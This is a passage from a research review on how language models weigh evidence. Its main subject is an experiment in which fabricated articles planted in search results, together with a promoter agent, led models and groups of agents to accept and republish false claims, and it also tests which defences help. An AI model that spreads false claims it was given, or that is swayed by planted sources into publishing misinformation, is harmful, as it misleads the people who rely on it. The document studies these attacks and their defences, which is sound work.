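Search greatly improved GPT-4o's judgment in Chen and colleagues' test, where the retrieved articles were ordinary news. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, studied what happens when someone plants false pages among the results. They mention a real case from 2026 in which paid services posted many promotional articles across the web about a nonexistent smart wristband, and several AI assistants recommended it.

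The researchers wrote 540 claims about things that do not exist, such as an invented Xiaomi wristband and a largest prime number. Qwen3-8B accepted 4.1% of the claims when given no sources. The researchers then gave the model ten search results per claim and varied how many were fabricated articles supporting the claim. The rest were genuine pages on related topics that did not mention the invented thing.

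Qwen3-8B accepted 88.1% of the claims when one of the ten results was a fabricated article, and at least 98.0% when five or more were. The first fabricated article had by far the largest effect, so limiting how many results could come from one author would not have helped much.

Five articles by the same author should count for little more than one. If each report of an event is twice as likely when the event is real, five independent reports raise the odds that it happened 32-fold, while five by one author only double them. The model couldn't reliably tell whether the articles were independent, because the prompt showed only a title and an excerpt for each source, without a date.

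#### Groups of agents

In the main experiments, six agents running on the same model discussed each claim over ten rounds. One had instructions to promote the claim. The other five could search a simulated web, and when they accepted a claim, they published an article supporting it. The table shows the share of claims these five accepted by the end, in the setup where all agents could communicate with one another. The last column comes from a smaller test with 100 claims, in which Qwen3-8B was the promoter.

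| Model judging the claims | No sources | Promoter uses the same model | Promoter is Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |

The Claude models and GPT-5.5 resisted false claims much better than the others, but they accepted more of them when an equally capable model argued for the claim. Yu and colleagues found that articles mattered more than conversation. Qwen3-8B agents accepted 85.0% of the claims when they could only search and 27.5% when they could only talk.

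One GPT-5.5 agent found a single article about the invented wristband, saw that the other results described different products, and answered that it was uncertain. In the next round, another agent said that it accepted the claim, and the first agent's search returned three articles about the wristband. It then accepted the claim and published its own article. All the support it had seen came from the promoter and from agents that had already accepted the claim.

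#### Warnings and corrections

The researchers tried several defences on groups of Qwen3-8B agents, which accepted 84.4% of the claims when no defence was used. Telling the agents to judge independently and assess sources before relying on them lowered this to 79.7%. Labelling the genuine pages as official left it almost unchanged, at 83.4%. Those pages did not mention the invented things, so the labels could help only if an agent noticed that no official page supported the claim.

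Information about the specific claim worked better. Adding an article that disputed the claim lowered acceptance to 57.1%, and a platform notice declaring it false lowered acceptance to 27.8%. But the experiment did not test the same notice on true claims, so it does not show whether the agents evaluated the notice or simply followed it.

#### Acceptance without true claims

All 540 claims were false, which makes the high acceptance rates harder to interpret. A plain article about a new wristband is reasonable evidence that the wristband exists, and a model that never believed such articles would be useless for recent news. Qwen3-8B might accept genuine products at the same 88% rate or a higher one. The clearest sign of poor judgment is that four Qwen models accepted an average of 82.4% of the logically, physically or legally impossible claims, which no article should have been enough to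 support.

The researchers also did not choose the claims to be newer than the models' training data. One claim dates the invented wristband to 2022. The models' lack of any memory of the wristband could have counted as evidence against the claim, but they usually accepted it anyway. A lack of memory would not be a reason to doubt an event from after the cutoff.

### Dates and controls in the five studies

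The studies differ in whether they gave the model a current date, whether its sources carried dates and whether true claims were included.

| Study | Current date in the prompt | Dated sources | True claims as controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, on PolitiFact statements | None described | No sources | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, always 26 March 2024 | Unclear whether the retrieved articles showed dates | Yes, 402 |
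| Guo and colleagues | None described | No sources | Yes, 40 |
| *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* | None in the prompts shown | No sources, though some facts contain dates | Only in some checks, not in the belief rates |
| Yu and colleagues | No | No, only titles and excerpts | None |

None of the five studies varied the current date while keeping the claims and sources the same, so none measured how the date affects the rejection of true claims or the acceptance of false ones. Chen and colleagues came closest, with matched true and false stories and a date in every prompt. An experimenter could run the same 804 stories with no date, the correct date, and a date from before the events. The statement that the model has not seen the news would need to be tested separately, because it reminds the model of its cutoff. The experimenter would also have to choose in advance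 which plausibility score counts as acceptance, because AUC alone does not give the acceptance rates for true and false stories.
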